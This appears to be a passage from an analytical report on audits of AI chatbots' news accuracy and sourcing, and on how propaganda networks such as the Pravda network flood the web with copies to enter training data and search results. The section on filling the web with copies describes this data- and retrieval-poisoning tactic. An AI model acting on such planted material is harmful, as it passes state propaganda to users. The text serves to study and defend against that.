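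AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, from a trade association for broadcasters, summarizes a study in which journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing was the main weakness, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing. The assistants had improved somewhat since an earlier BBC study.

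The journalists who graded these answers work for organisations that compete with the assistants for readers, and a historian would note this possible source of bias. But other people can fairly easily check whether an attribution is missing or wrong.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots by asking them about false claims circulating in the news and counting how often they repeat them. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that the rate across ten chatbots rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* quotes the figures for refusals, which change how this increase should be interpreted.

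| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Answered without repeating it | 51% | 65% |
| False claims as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |

If the chatbots had answered every question in 2024, with the same error rate as on those they did answer, they would have repeated 26% of the claims. About half of the rise comes from answering more questions, assuming that the questions they declined were no harder than the rest. The share of sound answers also rose. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in an audit of seven languages for *AI Misinformation Monitor*, counted both refusals and false answers as failures. By that measure, the failure rate of the chatbots in the table fell from 49% to 35%.

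Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) adds that the chatbots had also gained web access in the meantime, which helped with some prompts but exposed them to false pages on others. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found a rate of just over 28% among 11 chatbots. It used ten new claims, so the fall from 35% may reflect easier claims as well as better chatbots. Because these audits test only false claims, a chatbot that rejected every claim would get a perfect score.

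### Audits from the second half of 2026

Later tests show large differences between tasks. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

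The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) was less impressed when it asked models about fake images and false claims it had investigated. Several gave misinformation both before and after its fact checks appeared. A published correction therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer, even when a model could in principle find the correction.

In September, NewsGuard examined 168 answers that seven chatbots gave about the American midterm elections, to see how often they cited sites that look like local newspapers but have ties to political groups. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a site as partisan. The statements the chatbots took from these sites may have been accurate, but a reader who saw only the name of what seemed to be a local paper would not have known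 to check them.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's report on an audit of voting information from seven chatbots and search tools. Researchers at the Dewey Square Group, working for a nonprofit, asked the tools real voters' questions. In October, 13.9% of the answers on how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. The errors had little to do with propaganda. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of NPR's findings.

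The Decoder reports that Claude repeated 10% of the false claims in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, one of the lowest rates of any chatbot tested. The versions tested differ, and the tasks also require different skills. A model can reject a famous falsehood from general knowledge, but it has to find the current version of the right official page to give a registration deadline in Michigan.

### Filling the web with copies

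Publishers of false claims can post many copies online, either to take up more of a model's training data or to fill the search results it reads while answering. Repeated reports strongly sway some models in experiments, so this tactic could plausibly work.

Most of the real cases come from Russian networks. Sadeghi (2024), in *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims*, tested chatbots on stories from fake local news sites that John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff, set up after fleeing to Moscow. The chatbots repeated the stories in a third of their answers and cited the fake sites as authorities. Another group of sites, the Pravda network, republishes millions of pro-Kremlin articles a year in dozens of languages. NPR reports that at least one pro-Kremlin site has used generative AI to increase its output.

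Researchers disagree about how much effect this volume has. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots in 2025 for the *HKS Misinformation Review* and found that only 5% of the answers repeated Russian disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, usually with a warning. They attributed the failures to "data voids", subjects that reliable outlets have covered so little that a search finds mainly propaganda. If they are right, a single false article on a subject nobody else has written about might do as much harm as a thousand copies.

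The rates of a third and 5% differ partly because the questions differed. NewsGuard tests claims that it knows the networks have spread, so its rates measure how chatbots handle such claims, not how often users encounter them. The audit in seven languages fits either explanation, since failures exceeded 50% in Russian and Chinese, where propaganda may be more plentiful or reliable coverage scarcer.

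None of these audits isolated the effect of the number of copies. A researcher could test this by giving the same chatbot the same question with one copy of a false article in its search results, then with fifty, and varying the number of reliable pages alongside them. If extra copies cause the errors, a search system should group pages by origin and show the model one from each group. If the errors come from a lack of reliable pages, grouping will still leave one false page in the results, and the model needs to answer that it found no reliable source.

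### Which precautions are already there

Several precautions from the three traditions appear in these documents and audits, though seldom as a rule for weighing claims.

| Precaution | Developers' documents | Audits |
|---|---|---|
| Find out who is behind a source | Detailed for instructions, vague for claims | NewsGuard checks whether answers mention a site's political ties |
| Count copies as one source | Absent | Absent |
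| Judge a claim apart from its source | In examples, such as the changed bank details | The EBU rates accuracy and sourcing separately |
| Record how often each source has been right | Absent | Absent |
| Judge all the evidence on a question together | Attention in proportion to support, with no method | Absent |
| Express certainty on a defined scale | Everyday phrases, without percentages by default | Absent |
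| Leave a question open when evidence is lacking | OpenAI prefers no answer to a wrong one | NewsGuard's seven-language audit counts no answer as a failure |

The EBU comes closest to the historians' interest in where a report originated. Its toolkit for developers and newsrooms lists crediting the wrong outlet for syndicated material among typical faults. But an answer could credit three outlets correctly and still present one agency story as three separate confirmations.

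The last row shows a conflict between developer and auditor over abstention. OpenAI ranks abstaining above giving a wrong answer, and intelligence officers and historians can also abstain, by giving a 6 or withholding a verdict. But the seven-language audit penalises a refusal as much as a falsehood, so a developer who wanted a good score would have no reason to train a model to abstain. A fairer score would penalise refusals less than false answers, and would include true claims so that a model could not score well by denying everything.

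### Should there be a list of trusted sources?

A developer could replace the vague phrase "reliable sources" with a list of rated sources. NewsGuard sells such ratings, and it announced in May 2026 that they now appear in responses from ChatGPT and Gemini. It therefore has a commercial interest in audits that show chatbots choosing their sources badly.

Critics object that fixed lists entrench established institutions. A new outlet with no record would start with a low rating or none, and a model that never cited it would give it no chance to earn a better one. The intelligence code rates such sources F, meaning that their reliability cannot be judged. A list with one rating per outlet would also, like the code, ignore how an outlet's reliability varies by subject. If millions of people use the same assistant, these errors reach all of them.

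Models rank sources whether or not anyone writes the ranking down. Most of the models that Schuster and colleagues tested put government agencies and newspapers above individuals, and the models' stated preferences sometimes contradicted their behaviour. An unwritten ranking favours institutions as much as a list would, and an outlet treated unfairly has nothing to appeal against. If the list is published, critics can find the mistake and ask for a correction.

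This is a good argument for publishing whatever ranking a model uses, but a weaker one for making it fixed. Adding a list would not erase the preferences a model learned in training, so auditors would still have to test whether it follows the list. Propagandists can also use a public list to see which names to imitate or buy. Ratings by subject, with a date, a reason and a separate mark for unknown sources, would address several of the objections. They would work best as a starting point that strong evidence about a particular claim could override.
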